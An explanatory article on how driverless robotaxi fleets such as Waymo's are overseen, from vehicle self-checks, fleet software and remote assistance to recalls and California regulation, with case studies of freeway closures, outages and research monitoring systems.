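# How driverless vehicle fleets are overseen, and whether the oversight makes them safer

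## What a driverless fleet is and what there is to oversee

A driverless fleet is a group of vehicles that one company, the fleet operator, runs on public roads with no human driver on board. Most are taxis that passengers book on a phone. Waymo runs the best-known American service. It began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and is now a subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Tesla and Amazon's subsidiary Zoox also carry passengers in the United States, and Baidu and Pony.ai run large services in China. The operator usually also built the driving technology, but in Dubai, as Baidu (2026) announced in August, Baidu supplies the cars, Uber takes the bookings and New Horizon Luxury Transport operates the fleet.

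Many people help run and oversee a driverless fleet. Fleet operators monitor their vehicles with central software, employ staff who help vehicles that get stuck, and convene safety committees when something goes wrong. Governments grant permits and can withdraw them. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, objects to the word "autonomous" because "there is a lot of human components behind the scenes", he told Sataua (2026) in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*.

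The fleets now have thousands of vehicles. In November 2026 Waymo filed two recalls with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. A recall is the formal US process for fixing a safety defect, and for these fleets the fix is usually a software update. Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) reports that each recall covered 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole Waymo fleet. Waymo provides more than half a million rides a week. Pony.ai had 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September, according to wallstreet-online's *75 % mehr Umsatz*. Asianet Newsable's *Why Is PONY Stock Rising In Pre-Market?* (2026) quoted the company's finance chief as still aiming for 3,500 in 20 cities by the end of the year.

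The size of Tesla's fleet is harder to determine. The Texas register of automated vehicles listed 1,556 Tesla robotaxis on November 25, according to Tesla Mag's *822 Cybercab contre 734 Model Y*, more than double the 739 on October 9. But a registered car may not be carrying riders, as Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026) cautions, and the register leaves out Tesla robotaxis operating in other states.

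### The driving system and its limits

The hardware and software that drive the vehicle make up the automated driving system (ADS). It steers, brakes, accelerates, detects other road users and plans maneuvers around them. SAE International, a standards body, grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, the car steers and brakes while a human watches the road. At Level 3, the human may look away but must take over when the system requests it. Within set limits, a Level 4 system does all the driving and needs no human ready to take over. A Level 5 system would do the same without those limits. Shi, Wolf and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* that SAE's standard uses the term ADS only for Levels 3 to 5. The vehicles in driverless fleets are Level 4.

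The limits are the vehicle's operating conditions, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and hours in which the ADS may drive. Standards and regulations call these the "operational design domain". Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), a filing to the California commission that licenses passenger services, lists the conditions the state approved for Waymo's cars. They include freeways and city streets, all speed limits, all hours, and all rain and fog, but exclude widespread snow or ice on the road. Waymo can tighten the limits at any time, for some or all of its cars, so on a given day the fleet may be driving under stricter conditions than its permit sets.

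A permit is also weaker evidence of ability than it may seem. Waymo cars had permission to drive in all rain, but on faster roads they might slow down for a flooded lane without stopping, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

When a vehicle cannot or should not continue driving, it has to reach a minimal risk condition, which is a stable stopped state, ideally at the curb or on the shoulder. Waymo's cars choose where to stop much as they do for an ordinary drop-off, based on free curb space, surrounding traffic and detailed maps. Sometimes a car instead stops in a traffic lane and cannot continue by itself, which is called an immobilization. An immobilized car can block a bus or an ambulance even when its passenger is safe.

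### One trip from booking to drop-off

Waymo's filing has enough detail to follow a single ride across San Francisco. Decisions made outside the car affect the ride before anyone books it. State officials have approved the roads, and Waymo may have reduced the number of cars near a parade that afternoon. When the booking arrives, the central fleet software picks a car and sends it a destination. This software also monitors vehicles, sets limits and sends other commands. It is separate from the automated driving system (ADS), which drives the car to the pickup point.

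The passenger unlocks the car, gets in and presses a start button on the cabin screen. If a sensor detects an unbuckled seat belt, the car gives an automatic alert, and an agent from Waymo's Rider Support team may speak through the cabin loudspeakers. These agents typically answer a passenger's call within 60 seconds. They also have limited control over the car. If they see what looks like a crime in the cabin, they end the trip, the car pulls over, and they call 911.

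Suppose another Waymo car, a few streets ahead, meets an unannounced road closure. Waymo can route the rest of the fleet around it. The passenger's car then turns off early, even though its own sensors never detected the closure.

Further on, a truck blocks the lane and a worker is waving cars past. If the ADS cannot interpret the scene, it sends a request to a remote assistant, a person at a distant desk who looks at the car's camera images and sends back information or a suggestion. Waymo aims to answer within seconds. In remote assistance the ADS still does the driving, whereas in remote driving a distant person steers, brakes or accelerates.

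If the car and the truck collide, the car's software immediately alerts Waymo's staff. They check on the passenger and call for medical help if necessary, and they can send another car, a roadside crew or a tow truck. Police at the scene can reach Waymo's hotline through a code on the car's window, and staff can authorize an officer to switch the car to manual mode and drive it away.

At the destination, the ADS finds a place to stop, and the passenger can press a button to have the car pull a little further ahead. Requests for help, hard braking, unplanned stops and calls to Rider Support can all serve as operational signals, the recorded events and measurements people use to judge how the fleet is performing.

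### Five layers of oversight

Five layers of oversight either affected that ride or could have. The table describes them for Waymo in California; the details differ for other companies and places.

| Layer | Information it works from | Speed | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vehicle's checks on itself | Its own sensors, maps and fault detection | Fractions of a second | The car's speed and path; a stop |
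| Fleet software | Data from all the vehicles | Soon after one vehicle meets a problem | Routes, trip assignments, areas of service |
| Remote staff | One vehicle's cameras and data; passengers' calls | Seconds for a vehicle's request, up to a minute or so for a call | Advice to the ADS; help for passengers; a crew on the road |
| Company safety committees | Reports of events across the fleet | A day for a restriction, weeks for a recall | Where and when the whole fleet drives |
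| Regulators and police | Company reports, complaints, what officers see | Minutes for an officer on the spot, days to months for an agency | Permits, fleet size, area, hours |

Only the first layer is quick enough to affect a crash that is about to happen. In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a student on 24th Street in Santa Monica, California. The NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents, reports that the car was traveling at 17 mph and braked before hitting the student. The student had minor injuries. A remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan, then contacted 911 and later gave the car directions to the curb, but could not have altered the collision. The slower layers can affect such a crash only in advance, for example through a decision about how fast the cars should go near a school.

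Another weakness of the fleet software and the remote staff is that they depend on what the vehicle reports. On May 18, 2026, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributed this to the ADS putting too much weight on avoiding other hazards or failing to recognize the construction zone. An ADS that misses a closure presumably sends no request for help with it.

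The committees acted on a problem that the faster layers of oversight had missed. Waymo's Field Safety Committee met the next day and restricted freeway driving. The company's Safety Board considered the matter on June 1, asked for more information, and decided on a recall on June 8, long after the cars were off the affected roads. Waymo also fixed the problem before filing the recall in one of the two November cases, which involved cars that misjudged a police officer's hand signals. It completed the software update on November 6 and filed the recall on November 19, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

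Regulators have the most authority but, until recently, had little information. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the state's permits for driverless vehicles, used to learn of immobilizations from social media and news reports, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Under the April rules, companies must report immobilizations, system failures, miles driven and crashes. The DMV could previously only suspend or revoke a permit. The rules also let it limit the size of a company's fleet or restrict where, how fast or in what weather the vehicles drive, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. On November 11, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways,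 six days after three of them had entered a construction closure on US Route 101.

The DMV still gets much of its information from the companies, and relying on them has failed before. In October 2023 a car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, dragged a pedestrian 20 feet after a human driver had knocked the person into its path. The DMV revoked Cruise's permit after claims that the company had paused its video of the crash before the dragging began.

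Police officers see the cars directly, but only the ones they come across. Since the start of 2026, a California officer who sees an apparent traffic violation by a driverless car can issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer. The manufacturer must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it as a danger to others.

### How this differs from a safety driver

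A safety driver is a trained employee who sits in the driver's seat while the ADS drives, watches the road the whole time, and can take the wheel. When a Waymo car with a safety driver meets conditions outside its limits, the ADS alerts the driver, who may take over and continue the trip. Waymo's drivers may also take over whenever they see fit. A remote assistant, by contrast, gets involved when something prompts it. The rule text the California DMV (2026) proposed in January makes a similar distinction, defining an autonomous vehicle as one that can drive without a test driver or remote operator continuously supervising it.

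Companies mostly use safety drivers as a step toward driverless service. California now requires 50,000 miles of testing with a driver before an ordinary car can qualify for a driverless permit, and Baidu (2026) began its London road tests in July with safety operators on board. Companies can also go back to using safety drivers, as Waymo did after the November freeway ban, when it kept testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. Tesla's Cybercab, a two-seater, has no steering wheel or pedals for a safety driver to use. Cybercabs made up 822 of the 1,556 Teslas on the Texas register.

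A safety driver also affects how to interpret a crash record. If a car avoids a collision because a person grabbed the wheel, that is little evidence that its ADS is safe, so miles with and without a safety driver need to be counted separately.

### Two questions about safety

To find out whether driverless fleets crash less than human drivers, researchers compare a fleet's crashes with a human benchmark, the estimated crash rate of human drivers on comparable roads. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes that cause injuries than the human benchmark over more than 270 million miles.

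We can't tell from that 82% whether the oversight is part of the reason. The ADS might simply drive well, with remote staff and committees adding little beyond convenience. Or the cars might do well partly because people keep them away from floods, closures and freeways when they handle those conditions badly, in which case the same cars would crash more under laxer supervision.

The freeway ban is hard to evaluate for the same reason. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events, but the DMV judged them an "imminent hazard" to public safety. The ban may have prevented a construction worker's death, or it may have removed cars that would not have hit any of the workers. Crash totals alone are not enough to tell which is true. Finding out would require a comparison in which the oversight changed while the driving system and the roads stayed much the same.

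## The software that monitors and directs a fleet

Fleet software sets where, when and whether a car drives, and the car's automated driving system (ADS) controls how it drives. During Fleet Week 2026, a naval festival that draws crowds to San Francisco's northern waterfront, the city barred robotaxis from the area between 10 a.m. and 6 p.m. on three days, according to CBS News' *San Francisco cracks down on where robotaxis can go during Fleet Week*. Ordinary taxis could still enter. Operators could apply the ban through their fleet software, while each car outside the area still chose its own lane and speed.

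The ADS does not have to follow every instruction it receives. *A Multi-Domain Review of Challenges and Lessons Learned* (Rudin, Lettie et al., 2025), a study of operations centers by the nonprofit research organization MITRE, explains that when a remote assistant draws a route around an obstacle, the vehicle must still drive it safely or determine that it can't. The vehicle's ability to reject a route protects against bad advice from someone looking at a delayed picture, but it can also leave staff unable to move a stuck car. Bryant Walker Smith speculates in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that this may be one reason Waymo cars stopped in intersections during San Francisco's December 2025 power outage.

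Safety depends on more than the ADS. Operations centers exist mainly to keep the service running on time, but Rudin and colleagues found that the early ones may also affect safety, and that nobody has clearly separated the two roles. Continuing to send cars down a road that might flood, for example, is a routing decision that also changes the risk to passengers.

### What fleet software does

The software's most routine job is matching cars to bookings and choosing where they go between passengers. In May 2026, empty Waymo cars kept driving into Battleview Drive, a dead-end street in Atlanta, turning around and leaving. Artvoice's *Waymo Cars Invaded An Atlanta Neighborhood And Residents Fought Back* (2026) reports that residents counted up to 50 in one hour. Somebody put a child's plastic road sign at the entrance, and eight cars got stuck trying to turn around. Waymo told FOX 5 Atlanta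 that it had worked with its fleet partner to address the "routing behavior", but did not explain the cause (*Why a fleet of self-driving Waymo SUVs flooded a quiet Atlanta street*). Each trip would have been unremarkable on its own, so the fault presumably lay in whatever sent so many cars the same way.

The software also has to track which cars are fit to drive. Rudin and colleagues recommend that every vehicle continuously transmit at least its location, speed and direction, and they list charge, basic vehicle health and whether a passenger is on board as other key data. An update every second, or even every ten seconds, may be enough. These live data are a small part of what the car records. A car can produce terabytes in a few hours, and it normally transfers its full logs over a cable at the depot. If a sensor's readings drift but stay within tolerance, a monitor can flag the car for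 recalibration between trips. If the connection weakens, the car can send only the basic data or take a route where the signal was stronger on past trips.

Keeping a fleet charged is harder than it sounds. On July 4, 2026, traffic after a fireworks show stranded dozens of Waymo cars in San Francisco's Presidio, and some ran out of power (ABC7 San Francisco, *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets*, 2026). City officials told CBS News that the congestion kept tow trucks from reaching the disabled vehicles for hours. A car can measure its own battery, but someone with a view of the whole city could have predicted the gridlock and brought in cars with a low charge early.

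Limits for weather, closures and special events are often avoidance areas, regions on the map that the fleet must not enter. Staff learn of a hazard and draw the area, the software sends it to the cars, and the cars plan routes around it. Rudin and colleagues propose measuring how long this takes and how often cars enter an avoidance area anyway. They pay particular attention to cars that are already inside, or about to enter, when the limit takes effect.

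Some limits cover much more than one area. After California barred driverless Waymo cars from its freeways in November, the company also restricted freeway driving in its other markets, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026). Most freeway miles have no construction, but an operator that can't predict which closures its cars will fail to recognize can't limit the restriction to those stretches.

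Map updates give the ADS more information, but the ADS still does the driving. After the December outage, Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) announced updates that would tell cars about regional power cuts, so that they would cross intersections with dark traffic signals more decisively. Software that receives reports from many cars can distinguish a citywide blackout from a broken light, which a car that reaches one dark signal can't do.

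Fleet software may also decide which cars get human help first. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote assistant for confirmation. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the outage, and the company said a spike in these requests created a backlog. Rudin and colleagues suggest that when a queue grows like this, managers can add staff, take cars off the road or put the riskiest requests first. Smith suspects that weak systems for sorting and assigning requests may have made the delays worse. He also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. In such a jam, staff may need to free the car at the front before the ones behind it, even if those asked for help first.

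The operator can also send one command to many cars. As the blackout continued, Waymo told its fleet to pull over and park, then returned the cars to its depots in waves, according to Smart Cities Dive. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as its cars started having trouble. He called the episode an "operational management failure" and did not think the cars' own software had failed. A fault in central control, or an attack on it, could affect every car. The outage in Wuhan stopped many of Baidu's cars at once.

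Finally, the operator controls which cars receive new driving software and when. In a staged release, it installs the new version on part of the fleet and compares its results with the old version's before extending it to more cars. Rudin and colleagues warn that retraining an AI model can produce behavior the previous version never showed, so averages across versions can mislead. They recommend treating each release as a break in the data.

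A staged release can still miss problems. After the May freeway incidents, Waymo updated its software and resumed freeway driving in stages, starting in Phoenix on July 29. Within four months its cars were entering freeway construction zones again. Other problems appear only when many cars are together. In 2024, Waymo cars in a San Francisco parking lot kept residents awake by honking at one another. The cars honked when another vehicle reversed too close, which is sensible on a street, but Waymo had not anticipated how often this would happen in its own lots, according to IBTimes UK's *Driverless Electric Cars Spotted Pulling Out of Parking Spaces*. A software update reduced the noise.

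### Checking the car's perception: the Connected Dependability Cage

Much of this fails when a car misreads a scene and doesn't report a problem. In *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026), Aslam, Habib and colleagues at Clausthal University of Technology in Germany propose adding two monitors to the car and connecting them to a remote control center.

The Function Monitor checks whether several AI models, which can use different sensors, agree about the objects around the car. It calculates a "Safe Zone" from the car's speed, steering angle, braking distance and size, and ignores everything outside it. Inside the zone, it compares the type, distance and dimensions that each model assigns to an object. If the differences exceed thresholds from a prior hazard analysis, the monitor raises a safety flag, and the system stops using the model that disagrees with the majority.

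The Anomaly Monitor looks for scenes unlike those in the AI models' training data. A cyclist doing a wheelie might trigger it even if the training data included many bicycles. The car should then switch to a simpler form of perception without AI, which groups the points measured by lidar, a laser sensor, and fits basic shapes to them, such as rectangles for vehicles and cylinders for pedestrians. With this reduced view, the car can continue under tighter restrictions or stop. A flag from either monitor also starts a recording, which engineers can use to retrain the models.

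If the car can't resolve a problem, the control center receives an alert and the car's camera and lidar data. Control and responsibility for safety then pass to a human operator, who can change the driving mode, order an emergency stop, drive the car remotely or send someone to it. The car's system resumes control once the operator confirms that the problem is over. This gives people a larger role than remote assistance does.

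The researchers tested the monitors on one Volkswagen ID.3 in a parking lot, using two staged scenes. In the first, they put a box with a poster of a car on it in the road. The camera model classified it as a truck, while the lidar model did not classify it as a vehicle. When the poster entered the Safe Zone, the Function Monitor raised a flag and the car made an emergency stop. In the second scene, a person lay in the car's path. The Anomaly Monitor flagged the unfamiliar posture and the car stopped. After the researchers retrained the model on the recording, it recognized the person as a pedestrian, and the monitor no longer raised a flag.

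The researchers describe these demonstrations as qualitative. They report no rate of false alarms or missed hazards, and they did not test the switch to the simpler perception system. The car had only two perception models, so when the two disagreed, a majority vote could not show which was wrong. The researchers retrained the model on a recording of one scene and then repeated that scene, which gives little evidence of how the model would handle a different person lying on a different road. They used a single car, so they could not test how well the control center oversees a fleet.

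Even so, the design addresses the kind of failure that sent Waymo cars into closed freeway lanes. A separate monitor could flag the problem and prompt a call for help that the ADS would not have made. The Function Monitor would still miss the closure if every model failed to detect the cones.

### Ranking cars by urgency: FleetAgent

Remote staff can't watch video from thousands of cars. In *FleetAgent* (2026), Peng, Chen and colleagues at Purdue University and Toyota InfoTech Labs describe a cloud system that rates how urgently each car needs a person's attention.

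The car sends a message of about 40 kilobytes instead of its camera images, which would take about 25 megabytes. The message contains nearby map features drawn as lines, the position, heading and predicted path of each road user, and the path the car plans to take. In the cloud, a component called VecFormer converts each line or path into a single input for a language model, then keeps only the inputs most relevant to the car's planned path. The model writes a short description of the scene, an explanation and an assessment of the plan, and rates the urgency from 0 to 10. A 0 means the plan is safe and efficient, a 5 means it is safe but inefficient, and a 10 means there is an immediate danger.

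To test this, the researchers created examples of bad driving plans from nuScenes, a public collection of recorded human driving. They sorted the drivers' paths into 15 types, such as going straight while speeding up, and replaced some of the real paths with paths of a different type, which might run into the vehicle ahead or cross the edge of the road. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash drafted the explanations and urgency scores, and people checked and corrected them. This produced 12,754 examples for training and 1,982 for evaluation.

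If $s$ is the human-checked score and $\hat{s}$ is the system's rating, the researchers counted a failure whenever

$$\hat{s} < s \quad \text{or} \quad \hat{s} > s + 2.$$

Any underestimate counts as a failure, but an overestimate of up to two points doesn't, because missing an urgent case is usually worse than checking a case unnecessarily. FleetAgent failed on 12.12% of the examples. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model it was built on, failed on 15.14% when it received the same information as text, and OpenAI's GPT-4o failed on 13.63%. FleetAgent responded in an average of 4.41 seconds, compared with 8.64 for Qwen.

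The failure rate combines underestimates and overestimates, so it doesn't measure how many urgent cases FleetAgent would have missed. FleetAgent's response time was 4.41 seconds, during which a car traveling at 25 mph covers about 160 feet. That would usually be too slow to prevent a crash, but FleetAgent might help staff choose which stopped car to look at first. The researchers measured the response time with one processor handling one message at a time. At that rate, checking Waymo's 4,488 cars every ten seconds would take nearly 2,000 processors, though processing messages in batches, as the researchers intend, should reduce the number.

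They also tested FleetAgent offline, with no remote staff using its ratings. They did not test whether the explanations would help a person understand a scene faster, leaving that to future work.

A more basic problem is that the message contains only what the ADS has detected. If the ADS misses a row of cones, the message will omit them, and FleetAgent may rate a plan to drive through them as safe. A camera image would still show the cones. The compact message saves a great deal of data, but it leaves FleetAgent without the independent view of the road that the monitors in the Connected Dependability Cage try to provide.

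### The center around the software

Someone still has to act on what the software shows. Rudin and colleagues organize their MITRE review around seven elements of an operations center.

| Element | What the center needs |
|---|---|
| Remote assistance | Displays that quickly explain a car's situation, tested procedures, backup connections |
| Rider and customer support | A live view of the car and its surroundings, two-way voice contact, close links with remote assistants |
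| Performance monitoring | Data on both the fleet and the center, chosen to inform actual decisions |
| Incident response | A team that sorts reports, a person with authority to act, written procedures |
| Operational resilience | Plans for lost communications, disasters and cyberattacks, including a second site |
| Staffing ratios | Enough people in every role when demand rises |
| Organizational culture and models | Ways for staff to report problems, good shift handovers, clear roles across sites |

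The researchers visited two operations centers for driverless vehicles and drew on experts' experience at others. Much of their advice comes from aviation, hospitals and cybersecurity. Driverless vehicle companies contributed to the work, and the researchers didn't compare crash records between centers that follow the advice and centers that don't. The review is therefore better evidence of how centers operate and what experienced people consider good practice than of what prevents crashes.

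They found that many operations centers grew piecemeal as new needs arose. Companies often built tools for remote assistance and rider support before they thought about measuring performance. Engineers may also treat the operations center as an aid to testing even though it has become part of the service.

Rudin and colleagues recommend a team that receives reports from riders, the public and the vehicles, and directs them to the right people. Recent incidents support this recommendation. In Atlanta, residents who contacted Waymo about the empty cars initially got no reply, according to Artvoice. CBS News reports that San Francisco officials could not reach the company during the December outage until the mayor called personally. Waymo later accepted responsibility for the communication gaps. In both cases, people outside the company had information that its staff could have used to restrict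 the fleet.

The review also proposes counting incidents that recur after an operator has identified the cause. Waymo's return to closed freeway lanes in November looks like an example.

### Fifty cars on one street

In July 2025, the software engineer Riley Walz had about 50 Waymo cars sent to one dead-end street in San Francisco as a prank. He revealed it that October, according to *Road to nowhere* (Bedigan, 2025). The cars left after about ten minutes, and Waymo eventually disabled rides within two blocks until morning. Walz said that Waymo handled it well and that the few human drivers who came along laughed and drove around the cars.

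In August 2026, *A San Francisco 'tech prankster' got 50 Waymos ordered* (Hong, 2026) revisited the prank as an example of weak cybersecurity. Hong notes that California already required companies to show that they could safely monitor their fleets. But the bookings were ordinary requests and no one appears to have broken into Waymo's systems, so stronger protection against hackers would probably not have stopped the prank.

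No single car could have recognized the problem from its own trip. It had a booking, a legal destination and a passenger who didn't appear, which happens every day. Central software could have detected that far more cars were heading for the street than could easily turn around there, and held some of them nearby until the first ones left. Once the cars arrived, it could also have detected that passenger after passenger wasn't showing up.

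It's hard to know where to set the threshold for intervening. Walz compared the scene to the end of a big concert, and the two might look similar from the number of bookings alone. A low threshold would deny rides to people leaving real events, while a high one would let the cars pile up. Passengers not showing up is a clearer sign of a prank, but that only becomes apparent after cars have arrived. Disabling rides in the area also left anyone who lived within those two blocks without the service for the night.

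Counting the cars on a street would help with more than pranks. The cars in Atlanta weren't sent by a prankster, and residents said the visits had been increasing for about two months. *Double Parked Box Truck Confuses 20+ Waymos* (Herger, 2026) describes 23 Waymo cars lined up behind a van on Brannan Street in San Francisco in November 2026, apparently because the van had stopped in their lane and a double solid line kept them from passing. FleetAgent rates cars one at a time, so it might have given each of them about a 5, for safe but inefficient. Helping the first car and sending the later ones down another street would have been more useful.

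On July 4, 2026, a line of robotaxis waited behind a disabled Waymo at Lake and Arguello streets in San Francisco, according to SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026). Human drivers gradually realized that the cars weren't moving and went around them. From third or fourth in line, a disabled car ahead can look much like ordinary traffic. The waiting cars lacked the information that the front one had broken down, but Waymo's central software could have had it.

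## Remote assistance, remote driving and who is responsible

When fleet software finds a stuck car, a person usually has to help it, and what that person may do depends on the company. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked seven companies that run automated vehicles to describe their remote staff. All seven replied, but none would disclose how often the staff step in.

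### Three kinds of remote work

Remote monitoring means watching a vehicle from a distance. Newly Possible's *Automated Driving Roles*, which compares the terms used in different standards, describes a remote monitor as someone who only observes. That person may have no way of influencing the vehicle.

During remote assistance, the automated driving system (ADS) continues to drive the vehicle. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) follows SAE's standard in describing remote assistance as "information or advice provided to an ADS-equipped vehicle in driverless operation" by a person in another location.

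In remote driving, a distant person does some or all of the driving. *Taxonomy on Remote Human Input Systems* (2021) reproduces SAE's definition, which covers "real-time performance of part or all of the DDT" and also of the fallback. The DDT, or dynamic driving task, is the moment-to-moment work of driving: steering, braking, accelerating, and recognizing and responding to whatever is on the road. The fallback is the response when the system fails or leaves its operating conditions, usually a maneuver to a minimal risk condition.

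The boundary is less clear than these definitions suggest, because recognizing objects is part of the driving task. If an assistant tells a car that the yellow vehicle ahead is a school bus, the assistant has arguably done a small part of the driving. The 2021 taxonomy concludes that the ADS has to make such classifications itself, so an assistant can't supply them. It tentatively counts systems that do give a vehicle information about its surroundings as remote assistance.

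Six of the seven companies told Markey that their staff only assist. Interiano (2026) wrote in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that nobody can steer, brake or accelerate Aurora's driverless trucks from a distance. Zoox's remote staff monitor the fleet but give guidance only when a car requests it. Waymo, by contrast, wrote in *Advice, not control* (2026) that its assistants don't continuously watch any vehicle or set of vehicles.

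Waymo has one tool that comes close to remote driving. If a car stops in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained employee can prompt it to creep forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, until it is out of the lane. Waymo wrote in its letter to Markey that it had never used the tool outside training.

Tesla's remote staff can advise the car, change its path, nudge it a short distance forward or backward, and reboot its systems. As a last resort, they can drive it. Tesla told Markey in a letter that they can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can't drive it faster than 10 mph. Elsewhere in the letter, the company wrote that direct control starts only from a standstill. Remote driving is meant to move a badly placed car without waiting for a first responder or a Tesla employee to reach it.

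A few weeks earlier, however, Tesla executive Lars Moravy had said that the driving controls sit in a layer that "cannot be accessed from outside the vehicle", according to Futurism (2026). The two statements may be compatible if remote commands pass through the ADS, which has to grant access. But anyone who heard only Moravy's statement would have concluded that Tesla's staff couldn't drive the cars remotely.

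### From question to answer

A Waymo car's ADS requests assistance when it meets an ambiguous situation, sometimes even when it could confidently continue, because a second view adds a margin of safety. Software then matches the request with an available assistant whom Waymo has certified for that kind of question. The simplest requests are about whether anyone is still in the car or whether the cabin is clean, and the hardest are for a path around an obstacle.

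A remote assistant must understand an unfamiliar street within seconds. Zoox's staff see and hear what the car's sensors pick up, and can also see the move the ADS intends to make. Motional's staff receive a description of the situation and a proposed plan. They can approve the plan or suggest another, such as two lane changes to get around a crowded pickup area. They cannot access the cabin's cameras or microphones.

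The automated driving system (ADS) keeps driving while it waits for an answer. Waymo wrote that an answer takes a few seconds on average, and that the ADS resolves the vast majority of its requests itself before a person replies. A person's answer therefore matters mostly when the ADS couldn't resolve the request alone, which is presumably also when it is least able to detect a wrong answer.

When an answer arrives, the ADS checks it against current conditions. Waymo described one car that received a suggested route but waited because it had detected a cyclist about to enter the path. When the road cleared, the car backed up to make room, the assistant suggested merging again, and the car merged. After helping a car, the assistant returns to a common pool to wait for another car's request.

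Companies also use these exchanges to improve the driving. Motional told Markey that routes its staff have reviewed can become training data. In 2022, about 90% of its remote sessions dealt with unusual stationary obstacles, and by March 2026 only about 6% did. This suggests the cars got better at handling such obstacles, but Motional didn't give the total number of sessions, so it's not clear how much less help they need overall.

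### What the delays affect

Markey also asked how long signals take to travel between a vehicle and its remote staff. The figures in the table come from *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). A dash marks a figure the office did not publish.

| Company | Typical one-way delay (milliseconds) | Longest delay (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 | 500 |
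| Waymo, US staff | 150 | – |
| Waymo, staff in the Philippines | 250 | – |
| Nuro | 200 | – |
| Motional | 300 from vehicle to staff, 80 back | – |
| Zoox | – | 333 |
| Aurora | – | – |
| Tesla | – | – |

These figures leave out the time a person needs to look at the scene and answer. At 25 mph, a car covers about 9 feet in 250 milliseconds, but about 110 feet in three seconds.

Neither delay should affect emergency braking, which the ADS does on its own. Delay matters more in remote driving, because the remote driver sees an out-of-date picture and the command takes more time to reach the car. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and notes that nobody has established a similar threshold for remote assistance. Tesla, the only one of the seven companies whose staff drive the cars remotely, gave no delay figure.

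The office criticized Waymo because signals take two-thirds longer to reach its staff abroad than its staff in the United States. Waymo had argued that the network route matters more than distance, since its two American centers have the same delay despite being more than 1,000 miles apart. The dispute may not matter much for remote assistance, because an extra 100 milliseconds each way adds a fifth of a second to an exchange that already takes several seconds.

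Those several seconds can matter, though, because a correct answer can become wrong before the car acts on it. Axios' *What self-driving cars can learn from military drones* gives an example from Missy Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot who studies automated vehicles at George Mason University. A Waymo assistant told a car to turn left when the traffic light looked yellow in the video feed, but the real light had already turned red.

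Koopman (2025) describes a similar event in San Francisco, possibly the same one, in *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers*. A remote assistant told a Waymo car that a red light was green, and the car entered the intersection. A moped rider crossing on a green light fell and slid, presumably in reaction to the car. In *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman dates the incident to January 2024 and adds that no injuries were reported.

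If the connection fails completely, the companies rely on the vehicle to reach a safe state by itself. Aurora requires its trucks to stay safe even if nobody answers a request for help, for example by pulling off the freeway. Markey's office objects that this assumes the vehicle can pull over without guidance. The objection has some merit, because whatever made the vehicle request help may also be blocking its way to the curb.

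### Can a remote mistake cause an unsafe act?

The companies' letters contain the parts of an argument that remote assistance can't make a vehicle dangerous:

1. The ADS does all the driving.
2. The ADS can reject any advice it receives.
3. So a remote assistant's mistake cannot cause an unsafe act.

Zoox wrote that its cars would not act on "guidance that conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group whose guidance several of the companies follow, says remote assistance "cannot perform safety critical functions like the DDT" (the dynamic driving task, or real-time driving).

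The claim that the ADS does all the driving is true of steering, braking and accelerating, but doubtful for recognizing what is on the road. Koopman points out in *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems* that identifying an object or reading a traffic signal is part of the dynamic driving task, and that remote assistants do both.

Waymo replies that its cars often request a second opinion when they could go on without one, and that the ADS makes the final decision. Koopman answers that if a different opinion would have changed what the car did, the person who gave the opinion played a part in the result, and that otherwise there was no point in requesting it. A company could respond that a map also changes what a car does, and nobody calls the mapmaker a driver. That comparison may show that "driver" is the wrong word for an assistant, but it doesn't show that an assistant's mistakes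 are harmless, since a mapmaker who marks a one-way street in the wrong direction can still cause a crash.

It is also true that the ADS can reject advice, as the case of the cyclist shows, and Waymo tests this ability in every software release. But the ADS won't necessarily reject all bad advice. It can refuse a route that runs through a cyclist because its own sensors detect the cyclist. If it sends a question because it can't tell whether a signal is active, it may have no independent information to check the answer against.

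This seems to have happened in Austin, Texas, on January 12, 2026. A school bus had stopped in the right lane of East Oltorf Street to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms extended. A Waymo car with nobody on board approached from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop. It sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car then drove past while the stop arms were still out, which is illegal in Texas. There was no crash.

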